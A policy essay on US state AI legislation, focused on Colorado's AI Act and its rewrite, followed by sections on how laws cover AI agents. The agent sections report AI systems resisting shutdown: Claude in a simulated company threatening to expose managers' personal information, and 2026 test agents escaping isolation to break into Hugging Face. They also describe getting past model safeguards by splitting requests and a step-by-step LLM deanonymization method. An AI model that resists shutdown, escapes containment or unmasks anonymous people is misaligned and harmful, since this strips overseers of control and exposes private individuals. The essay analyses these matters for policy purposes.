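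Robert Rodriguez, the Democratic majority leader of Colorado's Senate, developed the bill with Connecticut state senator James Maroney. They wanted to pass identical laws that other states could copy. As the Colorado bill neared its final votes, Connecticut's governor said he would veto Maroney's version, according to The Sum & Substance's *“With reservations,” Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill* (2024). Colorado Governor Jared Polis's administration urged Rodriguez to settle for a task force. Rodriguez kept pushing for the bill, and it passed the Senate 28–7 and the House 41–22, with most House Republicans opposed.

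The Act covered AI systems that were a substantial factor in "consequential" decisions, such as those about jobs, loans, housing and medical care. Developers of these systems and companies that used them had to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The companies using them also had to assess each system's impact, run a risk management programme, notify people and offer appeals. These duties applied whether or not anyone intended to discriminate, which The Colorado Sun (2024) contrasts with older laws against intentional discrimination.

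Polis, a former internet entrepreneur, signed the bill on May 17, 2024, but criticised its "complex compliance regime". Within weeks, Polis, Attorney General Phil Weiser and Rodriguez himself said they wanted to revise it, according to xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), filed in a later lawsuit against the Act.

Revising the Act took two years. The Colorado Sun (2025) reported that an amending bill failed in May 2025 because tech companies, consumer advocates and legislators couldn't agree on the changes. That August, Polis called a special session, which produced four rival bills and drew more than 150 lobbyists, according to Business Law Today's *Colorado's AI Act*. Consumer advocates and part of the tech industry reached a tentative deal on a Sunday, but it had fallen apart by Monday morning. Rodriguez told the Senate that the tech industry had decided overnight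 that it preferred the 2024 law to the compromise, Kiowa County Press reports. A software trade group said only that the deal "fell short". Legislators then postponed the Act from February to June 30, 2026.

In April 2026 xAI, the developer of Grok, sued to block the Act. xAI argues in its complaint that Grok counts as a "high-risk" system because, for example, employers can use it to screen résumés and mortgage brokers can use it to process documents. If that reading is right, a law about a named harm covered a general-purpose model, which gave xAI a reason to fight it. The Justice Department moved to join the case on April 24, its first intervention against a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). Three days later the court paused enforcement, with Weiser's agreement. It has not ruled on whether the Act was constitutional.

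Legislators introduced the replacement, SB 26-189, on May 1. It passed 34–1 and 57–6, and Polis signed it on May 14, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). But a working group of tech companies, consumer advocates, hospitals and school districts had already spent months negotiating the policy behind it. Rodriguez sponsored both laws. In CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026), he calls the first one "pretty aggressive" and himself "maybe a little bit ahead of my time".

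The new law drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, the risk management programmes, the impact assessments and the reports to the attorney general. It mostly requires companies to inform people. A company must say when it uses automated technology in a consequential decision and explain an unfavourable result within 30 days. The person can then correct wrong data and ask for a human to reconsider, where that is commercially reasonable. The law leaves discrimination to Colorado's existing anti-discrimination statutes and divides responsibility between developer and user according to fault, as Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) explains.

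Even this version faces opposition. In July the FTC proposed a policy statement under which federal law might override it. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, asks Colorado to delay the duties, which are due to start on January 1, 2027, until at least a year after it finalises the rules. xAI has until 28 days after the state adopts its rules to ask the court to block the new law. It had not done so by mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*.

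### Did lobbying sink the law?

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) gives industry pushback and the xAI lawsuit as reasons for the rewrite of Colorado's law. Similar bills met similar resistance in Virginia, where the governor called the bill "burdensome" when he vetoed it, and in Texas, which limited its law to intentional discrimination. A commentary in Tech Policy Press argues that tech groups fight broad rules of every kind, listing California's vetoed frontier bill and New York's RAISE Act alongside Colorado's law. If so, industry opposition could explain both the gap on discrimination and the gap on frontier models.

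Still, the number of lobbyists measures effort, not influence. Business Law Today notes that in August 2025 the industry got only a delay, although one of the four bills offered repeal. Politicians also had doubts of their own. Polis supported a proposed ten-year federal ban on state AI regulation, according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026). Weiser opposed that ban but still wanted to lighten the Act. In *Attorney General Phil Weiser Testimony on Senate Bill 25-318* (2025), he suggested starting with disclosure and sparing companies that use AI from costly impact assessments.

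Tech companies lobbied hard on companion chatbots too, and states passed those laws anyway. One difference is that a chatbot law puts duties only on the few companies that run chatbots, while Colorado's Act put duties on almost anyone who used AI to hire, lend, insure, teach or treat patients. Hospitals, schools and small employers therefore had reasons to resist it alongside the software industry. A broad law on any subject would give more organisations a reason to oppose it, even if it had a memorable name.

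Connecticut considered a broad bill and later a narrower one to address the same harm, which both called algorithmic discrimination. The governor threatened to veto the broad bill in 2024. In 2026 the state enacted the narrower one, which stops employers from defending themselves against a discrimination claim by pointing out that an automated tool was involved. Courts may also count bias testing of the tool in the employer's favour. So a rule on algorithmic discrimination could pass once it covered only employment and amended an existing statute.

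### Old statutes and the Constitution

Connecticut's law also supports the idea that narrow bills pass because drafters can extend an existing offence or duty. This explanation fits laws on sexual deepfakes well, since Virginia, the first state to act, amended an old offence. It fits laws on companion chatbots less well, because no existing statute covered how companies should handle a suicidal user.

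Colorado's experience suggests that an analogue in existing law can even work against a new law. Discrimination in hiring and lending was already illegal in many forms, so opponents of the 2024 Act could argue that the state needed to enforce the old law rather than write another. SB 189 largely reflects that position. An old statute seems to help a bill when it has a small, visible gap, such as when a prosecutor can't charge someone over a fake video because the victim is an adult.

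Constitutional limits might also favour narrow laws. xAI argues that Colorado's 2024 Act would force it to change what Grok says, that the Act regulates conduct outside the state, and that its key terms are too vague. The Justice Department adds that the Act treated people differently by race and sex, because it exempted discrimination meant to increase diversity. Most of these arguments don't apply to a law against sexual deepfakes.

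But constitutional limits don't reliably predict what legislatures pass. Thirty-three states enacted laws on election deepfakes, although courts have since struck down some of them. The limits matter more for which laws survive, and even there the evidence is mixed. In September 2026, a federal judge refused xAI's request to block Minnesota's ban on nudification tools (MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026)). The ruling is weak evidence that narrow drafting helps a law survive, because the judge relied mainly on xAI's three-month delay in suing and did not address whether xAI was likely to win on the merits, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. xAI has appealed.

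### Did federal pressure steer the states?

In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to stop states from regulating AI, but the Senate rejected the idea. That December, President Trump issued an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to sue over state AI laws and told the Commerce Department to explore withholding broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. It also told the FTC to explain when federal law on deceptive practices overrides state laws that require changes to an AI model's "truthful outputs", as Tech Policy Press describes. The order singled out Colorado, but said the federal government should not override state laws on subjects such as child safety and data centre infrastructure.

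If these exemptions steered legislators, both subjects should have gained laws. Companion chatbot laws rose from two in all of 2025 to 14 by July 2026, but data centre laws went from 27 to 28 between the same points in the two years, by Babwah Brennen's count. The data centre laws did change in content, with fewer tax breaks and more restrictions, but local anger about electricity bills could explain that. States also passed at least six laws on health insurers' use of AI, which isn't among the exemptions he describes. So the child safety exemption probably helped chatbot bills but wasn't the main reason for them.

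The threat to broadband money left no clear pattern either. States that had not passed an AI law by July had more of this funding on average than states that had ($921 million against $742 million), as you would expect if the threat worked. But the difference reverses if California, which has since passed one, is counted with the states that had. The best evidence that pressure mattered is that only 29 states had passed any AI law by July, down from 39 a year earlier.

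Timing is the bigger problem for this explanation. Most deepfake laws predate the executive order, and Colorado's leaders wanted to change their Act in June 2024, before Trump returned to office. Federal pressure may have brought the Act to an end sooner, but it can't have caused the original imbalance.

### Do the parties simply agree on some harms?

Both Democratic and Republican states have passed chatbot laws. Two states, both Democratic, passed them in 2025, and six Democratic and eight Republican states passed the 14 laws of 2026. Frontier laws have so far passed only in Democratic states. Colorado's 2024 Act had little Republican support in the House, but many Republicans there supported its weaker replacement.

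This agreement is mostly about which subjects to regulate. Joint sponsorship barely changed, with sponsors from both parties on 32% of enacted AI laws in 2025 and 31% in 2026. Agreement also explains little because it is almost part of the outcome. Neither party controls every state, so a type of law can reach nearly all of them only if both parties are willing to pass it. It is still unclear why they agree on chatbots and not on discrimination, though sympathetic victims may be one reason.

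### Or do lawmakers respond to harm that has happened?

People have made sexual deepfakes of thousands of victims, and teenagers have died after months of talking to chatbots. No frontier model has caused a disaster that killed 50 people. State legislators who ignored names and headlines and looked only at the damage so far might well have passed roughly the same laws.

Salience explains the pattern roughly, but not exactly. Bans on facial recognition stopped spreading even though police have jailed people after false matches. Scammers have taken large sums with cloned voices, which most sexual deepfake laws don't cover. Discrimination is harder to judge because the victims rarely know about it. A rejected job applicant usually can't see whether software ranked them, let alone how it ranked other people. When Polis signed SB 189, Senate President James Coleman said he once got no reply to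 a job application, then got the job after applying under a different first name. The story is memorable, but it seems to be about a human employer.

Harms that researchers have documented don't automatically get legislators' attention, either. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) examined all 18 reports that state AI committees had published. The reports stressed benefits more than risks, and their accounts of the risks were often brief and only partly matched those in the research literature. So if lawmakers do act on real harm, it is probably harm they can see, which makes this explanation hard to distinguish from salience.

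### Eight cases compared

The table scores eight problems on the explanations that vary most from problem to problem. The first five each have laws in several states or in a growing number of them. Laws on the last three stalled, shrank or stayed in a few places.

| Case | Vivid event | Name | Identifiable victim | Legal analogue | Organised opposition | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual deepfakes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Little | Laws in 48 states |
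| Election deepfakes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | Little | Enacted in 33 states, some blocked by courts |
| Companion chatbots | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Some | 14 laws in the first half of 2026 |
| Insurers' AI denials | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | Some | At least six laws in the first half of 2026 |
| Algorithmic pricing | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | Some | Several narrow laws |
| Police facial recognition | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Strong | Few new bans, limits in 15 states |
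| Algorithmic discrimination | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | Strong | Broad bills failed, Colorado's law cut back |
| Frontier models | No | Partly | No | No | Strong | Laws in three states |

Organised opposition separates the two groups best. It is strong in all three weaker cases and in none of the others. The name column separates them poorly, because facial recognition and algorithmic discrimination have familiar names but are among the weaker cases, while insurers' use of AI to deny treatment has no agreed name and still received laws. A vivid event doesn't separate them well either. The victim column does a little better, mainly because of frontier models.

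There are good reasons not to trust this result very much:

- **The scores came after the outcomes.** It is easy to call opposition "strong" when a bill has failed. Companies fought California's stricter chatbot bill hard, and changing that one score to "strong" would spoil the perfect match. The "some" for insurers and pricing is closer to a guess.
- **Eight cases are very few.** There are 56 ways to pick three cases out of eight. If each of five columns marked three cases at random, the chance that at least one column would match the three weak outcomes exactly is about 9%.
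- **Opposition isn't independent of the bill.** Broad bills attract opponents, so the column may really be measuring breadth.
- **Names can follow attention.** "Companion chatbot" entered state law only after a teenager's death had made the news, so its "yes" may be a result of the publicity.

A second comparison stays within one legislature, which avoids some of these problems. In its 2026 session, Colorado cut back its discrimination law and passed a chatbot safety law. It also dropped three bills that would have limited police access to data that can identify people, according to Colorado General Assembly's *Information Technology and Artificial Intelligence*. The same governor and party were in power throughout, so neither alone can explain the different outcomes. The December 2025 federal order singled out the discrimination law and exempted child safety. That difference in federal pressure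 could help explain why those two laws fared differently, but probably not why the police bills failed. The results fit the opposition column if the police resisted limits in Colorado as they have elsewhere.

Salience may also explain which bills legislators write, while opposition may better explain which ones pass and keep their original duties. For example, publicity may explain why legislators introduced so many chatbot bills, and weak opposition may explain why so many deepfake bills passed. Frontier model bills don't fit this explanation as well, because they haven't failed unusually often. Opposition could still matter there if it discourages legislators from introducing bills at all, but counting failed bills wouldn't reveal that.

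### How could a study separate the causes?

Researchers have done very little statistical work on which AI bills pass. Migineishvili and colleagues cite a finding by Parinandi and colleagues that states with AI committees were more likely to pass consumer protection laws. But a legislature that already wants to regulate AI is more likely to set up a committee, so the finding doesn't show that committees produce laws. It also doesn't measure the effects of names, events or lobbying.

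A better study would collect every state AI bill since 2019, including those that failed, and merge duplicates from the two chambers. Researchers who didn't know the outcomes would code each bill, using evidence from before the vote. For salience, they could count local news stories in the months before a legislator filed the bill. The share of those stories that used the same term would measure nameability. The bill's text would show whether it amended an existing statute and how many industries it put duties on. The study should also follow laws after enactment, because otherwise Colorado's 2024 Act would count as a success.

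The effect of opposition would be the hardest to measure, because lobbyists don't spend time on bills with no chance of passing. A simple comparison might find that bills with many opponents pass more often, even if opposition makes each bill less likely to pass. One way around this is to compare nearly identical bills between states where the affected industries were large before AI became an issue and states where they were small. Even then, the results from the 50 legislatures wouldn't be independent, because states copy one another.

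Events and federal pressure offer cleaner comparisons. If a well-publicised death makes chatbot bills that legislators had already filed more likely to pass, the death must explain the change, rather than the text of the bills. To test the effect of federal pressure, researchers could check whether bills on exempt subjects became more likely to pass, relative to other AI bills, after December 2025.

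None of this would fully separate names from attention, because nobody can randomly assign names to real problems. In an experiment, though, researchers could send legislators a summary of the same proposal, using a popular term for half of them and a plain description for the other half, and also vary whether the proposal covers one industry or many. Schiff and Schiff's email experiment was similar, but it measured clicks. Asking for a meeting about sponsoring the bill would be a much better test. If the popular term made no difference but the number of industries did, nameability would look much less important than breadth.

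## Which harms from AI agents fall outside rules written for named uses?

Suppose a shop ships a $1,500 guitar to a buyer it knows only by a username on a music forum, and the buyer never pays. The shop's owner gives an AI agent access to an email account, a browser and a payment card, and types, "Find out who runs this account and get my money." The agent only has to read posts, search the web, buy a report and send some emails. This job combines detective work and debt collection, but the same agent could also be used for unrelated tasks, such as ordering guitar strings.

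### Why is it hard to list what agents do?

Users set an agent's tasks after its release, so the company that built this one never chose to have it chase a debt. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 30 prominent agents, all of which could handle vague instructions and adapt to new tasks. Their developers mostly advertised them for research, automating office work, or filling in forms and making bookings online. Any of those descriptions could cover the shop owner's request, but a legislator reading them would have no reason to think of it.

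A harmful result can also come from steps that are each legal and ordinary. To identify the buyer, the agent summarises posts, runs searches and ranks the possible matches. People ask AI models for these tasks every day, which makes the problem hard for the models' own safeguards to detect. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier researcher who got past such safeguards by splitting the identification of anonymous interviewees into small, harmless-looking requests.

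Finally, several parties share responsibility. One company may have trained the model, another built the agent and a third sold the buyer's address, while the owner only typed a sentence. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) explain in *Regulating AI Agents* that a model's developer can't fully anticipate risks that appear only when the model is combined with particular tools. Businesses that use agents, in turn, may not know how the model behaves. Staufer and colleagues point out that customers of HubSpot's agent builder, for example, can't inspect the underlying model's behavior. If a rule puts all the duties on one party, they will often fall on one that couldn't have foreseen the harm.

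### Which laws apply to the guitar shop's agent?

The table goes through the job in order and checks it against American laws on particular technologies and practices, plus one EU rule.

| What the agent does | Laws that might apply | Do they? |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the buyer's public posts and infers a city, job and age | Biometric privacy, hacking | No |
| Searches the web and compares the buyer with people's LinkedIn pages | Biometric privacy, hacking | Probably not, if the pages are public |
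| Pays $30 for a report with a home address | Credit reporting | Only if the report legally counts as a credit report |
| Emails the buyer to demand payment | Bot disclosure, companion chatbots, debt collection | Mostly not in the US, but EU rules require the agent to disclose that it is AI |
| Emails the buyer's employer about the debt | Debt collection | Not under federal law |

Deepfake laws don't apply, because the agent doesn't fabricate anyone's face or voice. Biometric laws don't apply either. Illinois's law, for example, excludes writing samples. The main federal hacking law punishes access without authorisation, and a federal appeals court concluded in 2022 that copying public LinkedIn profiles probably doesn't violate it. If the agent guessed the buyer's password to read private messages, hacking law would apply even though it doesn't mention AI.

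Existing rules come closer to covering the emails. California's 2018 bot law covers bots that deceive people in order to sell something or influence a vote, and a demand for an old debt probably does neither. Rules for companion chatbots don't fit either, because one demand for money isn't a companion relationship. Federal debt collection law restricts contact with a debtor's employer and relatives, but it mainly covers firms that collect debts for others, so it would apply to a collection agency that used the agent this way but not to the shop. Some states, including California, also cover businesses that regularly collect their own debts.

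None of these laws covers the identification itself. If the buyer had also used the account to write about an illness or about leaving a violent partner, the shop's owner would now know who wrote those posts, even though the agent hadn't broken into anything, lied to anyone or published anything.

Without the agent, the owner would probably have had to sue and ask a court to make the forum reveal the buyer's name. American courts usually require some evidence for the claim before they order that. The owner could legally have investigated by hand instead, but few people would spend days on that for $1,500. Much of anonymous users' protection came from the amount of work needed to identify them.

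### How well can AI identify anonymous people?

Lermen and colleagues measured how far the cost of identifying anonymous users has fallen. They studied 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, whose identities were known because they had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. A language model summarised each user's posts and removed names, usernames and links. An agent with web search then tried to identify each person. It named 226 of them correctly (67%) and 25 incorrectly, and declined to answer for almost all the rest. About nine in ten of the names it gave were right. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

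A second experiment dropped the open web so that the researchers could compare methods on the same data. The task was to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to the right accounts in a pool of about 89,000 Hacker News users. It worked in four steps:

1. A language model turns each user's posts into a short biography.
2. Software converts every biography into a list of numbers, arranged so that similar biographies get similar numbers, and finds the 100 closest to the target.
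3. A model picks the best match from the 100, and a more capable one checks it.
4. The checking model gives a confidence score, and the attacker ignores matches below a chosen score.

With the threshold set so that 99% of its answers were right, the method found 45.1% of the people. Without the third step, it found 4.4%. An adaptation of an older technique, which researchers had used to link anonymous Netflix ratings to named film reviewers, found 0.1%.

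The method relies mainly on what people write about, not on their style, so rewording a post wouldn't do much to hide who wrote it. People also become easier to identify as they reveal more small details. In a test on Reddit users who discuss films, Lermen and colleagues split each person's activity into two profiles and tried to match them. At 90% precision (nine in ten matches correct), they matched 3.1% of users whose two profiles had one film in common and 48.1% of those with ten or more.

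These rates are probably too high for people who are trying to hide. The Hacker News users had made their identities public, so they may have been careless about what else they revealed. A more realistic test used interviews with scientists, which Anthropic had released after removing some identifying details. The agent identified 9 of 33 scientists and apparently got two wrong, but the researchers had to judge the matches by hand and couldn't be certain.

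The shop's owner has another reason for caution, because the buyer may not have a LinkedIn page at all. If so, any name the agent picks from LinkedIn belongs to someone else. Lermen and colleagues give a formula for this, which in simpler notation is:

precision = p·c / (p·c + p·w + (1 − p)·f)

Here p is the share of targets who are in the pool. The agent gives the right name for a share c of those targets and the wrong name for a share w. It also names someone for a share f of the targets who aren't in the pool. Suppose c is 50%, and w and f are 5% each (made-up numbers). If every target is in the pool (p = 100%), 91% of the names the agent gives are right. If only one in ten is (p = 10%), 50% are right, and half of the $1,500 demands over the guitar go to the wrong people.

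An attacker can avoid most of these errors by answering only when very confident. In one of the Reddit tests, 90% of the method's identifications could still be correct even if only one target in 10,000 had a match, but it would then find only about 9% of the people who had one. An attacker who only wants to be paid has little reason to be that careful.

### How does this compare with face search?

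Face search and identification from text can both put a name to a stranger, but the laws treat them very differently.

| | Face search | Identification from text |
|---|---|---|
| Starts from | A photograph | Ordinary posts |
| Needs | A large collection of face images | A general-purpose model and public information |
| City bans on government facial recognition | Covered | Not covered |
| Illinois biometric privacy law | Covered | Not covered |
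| EU ban on scraping images to build face databases | Covered | Not covered |

San Francisco's facial recognition ban stops a detective from asking software to identify a protester from a photo. The detective could still ask an AI agent to find out who runs the protesters' anonymous account, although the city's general rules on surveillance technology might apply. The EU's ban on scraping facial images is narrow too, and doesn't cover scraping other data, such as voice samples, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU Commission Issues Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Under EU AI Act* (2025). The nine prohibited practices in the European Commission's *AI Act* don't include identifying people from what they write.

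Part of the reason may be that the capability has no familiar name. Researchers call it "deanonymization", but few other people use that word. "Doxxing" is familiar, and several states have laws against it, but it means publishing someone's identity or address, usually to hurt them. The shop's owner hasn't published anything, and the word doesn't cover identification alone.

This example is weak evidence, though. The study appeared only in February 2026, and facial recognition was on sale for years before any city banned it. Identification from text also lacks a famous victim, so low public attention could explain the absence of laws just as well as the lack of a name can. Campaigners against face search could point to Clearview, a company with a product to ban, but Lermen and colleagues used publicly available models, so there is no equivalent company. They also doubt that AI providers could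 detect such attacks.

### What is an agent's "intended purpose"?

The EU's AI Act doesn't define "agent". The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* says the Act's definitions of AI systems and general-purpose models are broad enough to cover agents, but calls the Commission's thinking on agents "only preliminary". Some rules apply to most agents whatever they do, such as the duty to tell people they are dealing with AI, which took effect in August 2026. Heavier duties apply only to high-risk AI systems. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) notes that the Act largely doesn't apply to systems outside its categories.

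Under the Act, whether a system is high-risk depends largely on its intended purpose, meaning the use its provider specifies in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. That works for software that only sorts CVs, but Gardhouse and colleagues say it is an open question whether an agent's provider could avoid the high-risk category simply by stating that the agent was for something else.

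The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026) would classify a system as high-risk if its provider presents it as useful for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses. A disclaimer in the terms of service wouldn't be enough if the advertising promotes those uses. In *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026), DLA Piper reads this as a presumption against broadly marketed systems and thinks it may be hard to rebut, since many providers openly advertise their products for recruitment and legal work.

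The proposal is a sensible way to fit a system without a fixed purpose into a law based on purposes. But it does little for the guitar buyer, because the Act's list of high-risk uses doesn't mention debt collection or identifying people from text. The nearest entry is assessing creditworthiness, which, according to DLA Piper, the draft defines as someone's ability and willingness to pay. An agent that decided which debtors were worth pursuing might count as doing this, but one that only finds one debtor and sends an email probably wouldn't.

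The buyer's protection therefore depends on how the provider advertises the agent for other jobs:

- **The provider markets it for everything.** The agent is high-risk because someone could use it to screen job applicants. The provider then has to manage its risks, including those from foreseeable misuse, which might lead it to put some limits on identifying strangers.
- **The provider clearly excludes high-risk uses everywhere.** The agent isn't high-risk, and the owner's request doesn't make it so. If the owner had used it to screen job applicants instead, the shop itself could have taken on a provider's legal duties.

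Wilson Sonsini's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026) explains that foreseeable misuse isn't in itself part of a system's intended purpose. An agent therefore isn't high-risk just because people will predictably use it to unmask strangers, but if it is high-risk for another reason, its provider has to consider that misuse.

The draft deals better with tasks split into harmless-looking steps. Wilson Sonsini reports that several AI agents count as a single system if they feed information into one decision. A company can't avoid the hiring rules by having one agent score applicants, another summarise the scores and a third suggest whom to reject. But this helps only when the agents' combined use is on the list.

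Even when an agent is high-risk, the Act's requirements may fit it badly. The Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy, which Gardhouse and colleagues think suits image recognition better than, say, an agent that allocates scarce housing assistance, where no single answer is clearly correct. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) concludes that high-risk agents can't currently meet the Act's requirements if their behaviour drifts over time in ways nobody can trace. The draft guidelines aren't binding, however, and the rules for the listed high-risk uses don't apply until December 2, 2027.

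### What do developers disclose about their agents?

If nobody can list an agent's uses in advance, regulators and the public might at least want to know what it can do and how its developer has tested it. Staufer and colleagues searched public documents on 30 agents for information on eight topics covering safety, evaluation and social impact. They found nothing for 135 of the 240 entries (one per topic for each agent). The share with no information was 66% for agents aimed at businesses, 60% for browser agents and 44% for chat assistants.

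Only four agents had a safety report about the agent itself rather than the model inside it. That matters because a model that is safe in conversation may behave differently once it has a browser and a payment card. The researchers found no information about outside testing for 23 agents.

For 21 agents, the researchers also found no sign that the agent tells people by default that it is AI. Six look like ordinary human visitors when they browse, so a forum that prohibits automated profiling might not notice them. Four ask for approval only before high-risk steps, such as logging in or paying. If the guitar shop's agent worked this way, it might ask the owner before spending $30 on an address, but not before emailing the buyer's employer.

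An empty entry means the researchers found no public information; the developer may still have done safety work. The researchers didn't test the agents, and only four developers sent substantive comments. The information dates from the end of 2025, so some of these products will have changed since, and the EU's disclosure duty now applies to many of them. An earlier edition, *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), also found plenty of information about what agents can do and little about safety. The two editions used different criteria, so comparing them can't show whether disclosure is improving.

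### Does existing law already cover most of the harm?

A good objection is that the law mostly prohibits acts, whatever tool someone uses. Threatening a debtor is illegal whether a person or an agent writes the email, so legislators don't need to list the uses of agents.

Nannini and colleagues provide some of the best support for this view. They sort agents into nine categories, such as customer service, recruitment and coding, and match what the agents do to the EU laws that apply. A sales agent that writes personalised emails, for example, comes under data protection and electronic privacy law as well as the AI Act. They advise providers to first list the agent's actions, the data it handles, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. Steptoe's *AI Agents* similarly describes overlapping EU laws that apply to agents even though none is specifically about them. American law has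 more gaps, and the guitar shop is a reasonable test of it.

If the agent pretends to be a lawyer or invents a court date, it is deceiving the buyer. But offences involving fraud and threats generally require intent, and the owner asked only for the money. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic put its model Claude in a simulated company and told it to pursue a broad goal, such as promoting American industrial competitiveness. Claude found emails showing that managers planned to shut it down, and threatened to reveal personal information unless they cancelled the plan. An agent that came across embarrassing posts by the guitar buyer could make a similar threat, and a prosecutor would struggle to prove that the owner or the developer intended it.

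Under agency law, people who appoint someone to act for them are responsible for much of what that person does. Software isn't a legal person, so courts would have to extend the rule by analogy or treat the agent's emails as the shop's own. Either way, the shop would probably be responsible for messages sent in its name. It is less clear who pays when an agent exceeds its instructions. *Acting with AI* (2026), a paper on liability for agents, discusses personal agents that allegedly committed their users to major sponsorship payments.

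Product liability law mainly compensates people for injuries and damaged property, and losing one's anonymity is neither. The buyer would also have trouble arguing that the agent was defective, since it did what the owner asked.

**Privacy.** The result depends heavily on where the buyer lives. EU data protection law covers personal information even when it is public, so the shop would need a lawful reason to build a profile of the buyer. Recovering a debt might justify looking up a name and address, but would hardly justify recording an illness. In the United States, people who sue over privacy usually have to show that someone intruded on something private or publicised private facts. State data privacy laws mostly exempt publicly available information, and many also exempt small businesses.

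The reply is largely right about the threats and emails, and it is stronger in the EU than in the United States. It is weakest on the identification, which American law mostly permits. It also depends on victims being able to enforce their rights. The buyer may never learn that an agent was involved, the evidence may be in logs that only the agent's developer holds, and few lawyers would take a case over one unpleasant email.

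Legislators might also decide to leave the gap open because some of these uses are justified. The buyer had kept a guitar without paying for it. A ban on identifying people from their posts would also stop harassment victims from tracing their harassers and reporters from exposing a lobbyist's fake accounts. The law could make exceptions for uses like these, but listing the good uses of an agent is no easier than listing the bad ones.

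## How did lawmakers respond to the AI agent incidents of 2026?

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, announced that a swarm of AI agents had broken into part of its production systems. Five days later, OpenAI said the agents were its own. It had been testing advanced models in an environment that should have been isolated, and they had escaped. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, later reported that about 700 agents had carried out the attack, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

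In an earlier breach, in June, an OpenAI agent got into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of it only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). By then, members of Congress had already introduced two of the four main federal bills on agents. The public heard about these cases out of order, as it did with the teenagers who died after talking to chatbots.

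These incidents are a test of whether a vivid event and a familiar name can lead lawmakers to write rules for a general-purpose technology. Novelists and AI researchers had written about "rogue AI" for years, so the name was already familiar. If the mechanism works as described, lawmakers should have introduced many more bills after July, and those bills should mostly cover agents breaking into computers, as they did in the news.

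### Two bills that were already written

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced the AI AGENT Act on July 21, the day OpenAI admitted its role in the breach. He cited the breach, but he had published a draft on June 29, before Hugging Face announced it. The stated purpose of that draft, the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), is "to promote competition and reduce consumer switching costs". Tech Policy Press describes it as an attempt to make agents a counterweight to the power of online platforms.

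The bill would apply when a user authorises an agent to act for them on a platform with more than 50 million American customers or subscribers. The platform would have to let the agent do what the user could do, such as buying things or changing account settings. In return, the agent would owe its user duties like those of a trustee. It would have to protect the user's data, follow instructions, keep records and avoid profiting at the user's expense, and no contract could remove these duties. Companies that offer such agents would have to register with the FTC, which could remove them from the register. Under the June draft, people who run an agent only for themselves would also have to register.

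The bill therefore deals with agent behaviour in general, at least on large platforms. It has little to do with break-ins or with OpenAI's test agents, which weren't shopping for a customer. The draft's closest provision to a rule on break-ins lets platforms block an agent that "repeatedly facilitates fraudulent or malicious activity".

Warner's bill mostly leaves out harm to anyone other than the user. The guitar shop's agent would owe loyalty to the shop's owner, and a duty to follow the owner's directions would, if anything, favour a thorough search for the buyer. Even users wouldn't be fully protected. Davis Wright Tremaine gives the example of someone who tells an agent to book a good hotel in New York and gets a much more expensive room than they expected. The bill doesn't specify who bears the loss when an agent goes beyond what its user authorised.

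Another bill in the same package, the Secure AI Development Act, is more relevant to what happened at Hugging Face. It would require a secure testing environment for the most advanced models before deployment and set up a voluntary system for reporting AI safety incidents, similar to the one in aviation (Sen. Mark Warner's office, *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda*, 2026).

#### The AI Kill Switch Act

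Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23. In a post quoted by his office, Lieu presented it as a response to a model that "has gone rogue and escaped its guardrails". But the drafting had started before the publicity, as with the Superfund law after Love Canal. The copy of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) on Lieu's website is date-stamped July 13, three days before Hugging Face's announcement. In late June, Moran had also introduced a separate bill on reporting AI incidents, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026).

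The Kill Switch Act covers AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, and companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them. These companies would have to be able to shut a system down and cut off its users. They would also have to report any "covered incident" to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. The bill lists four kinds:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
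- It does something its developer or operator didn't intend, and at least ten people die or the damage reaches $100 million.
- It hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend, which the bill calls a "loss-of-control scenario".

After an incident, the department could order the company to restrict the system or shut it down. A company that ignored an order could be fined up to $20 million a day, which is 20 times the maximum fine for a first violation of Illinois's frontier law. Companies could ask the department to reconsider, although this wouldn't suspend the order, and could go to a federal appeals court. Their rights would be clearer than under the unpublished federal framework for reviewing model releases.

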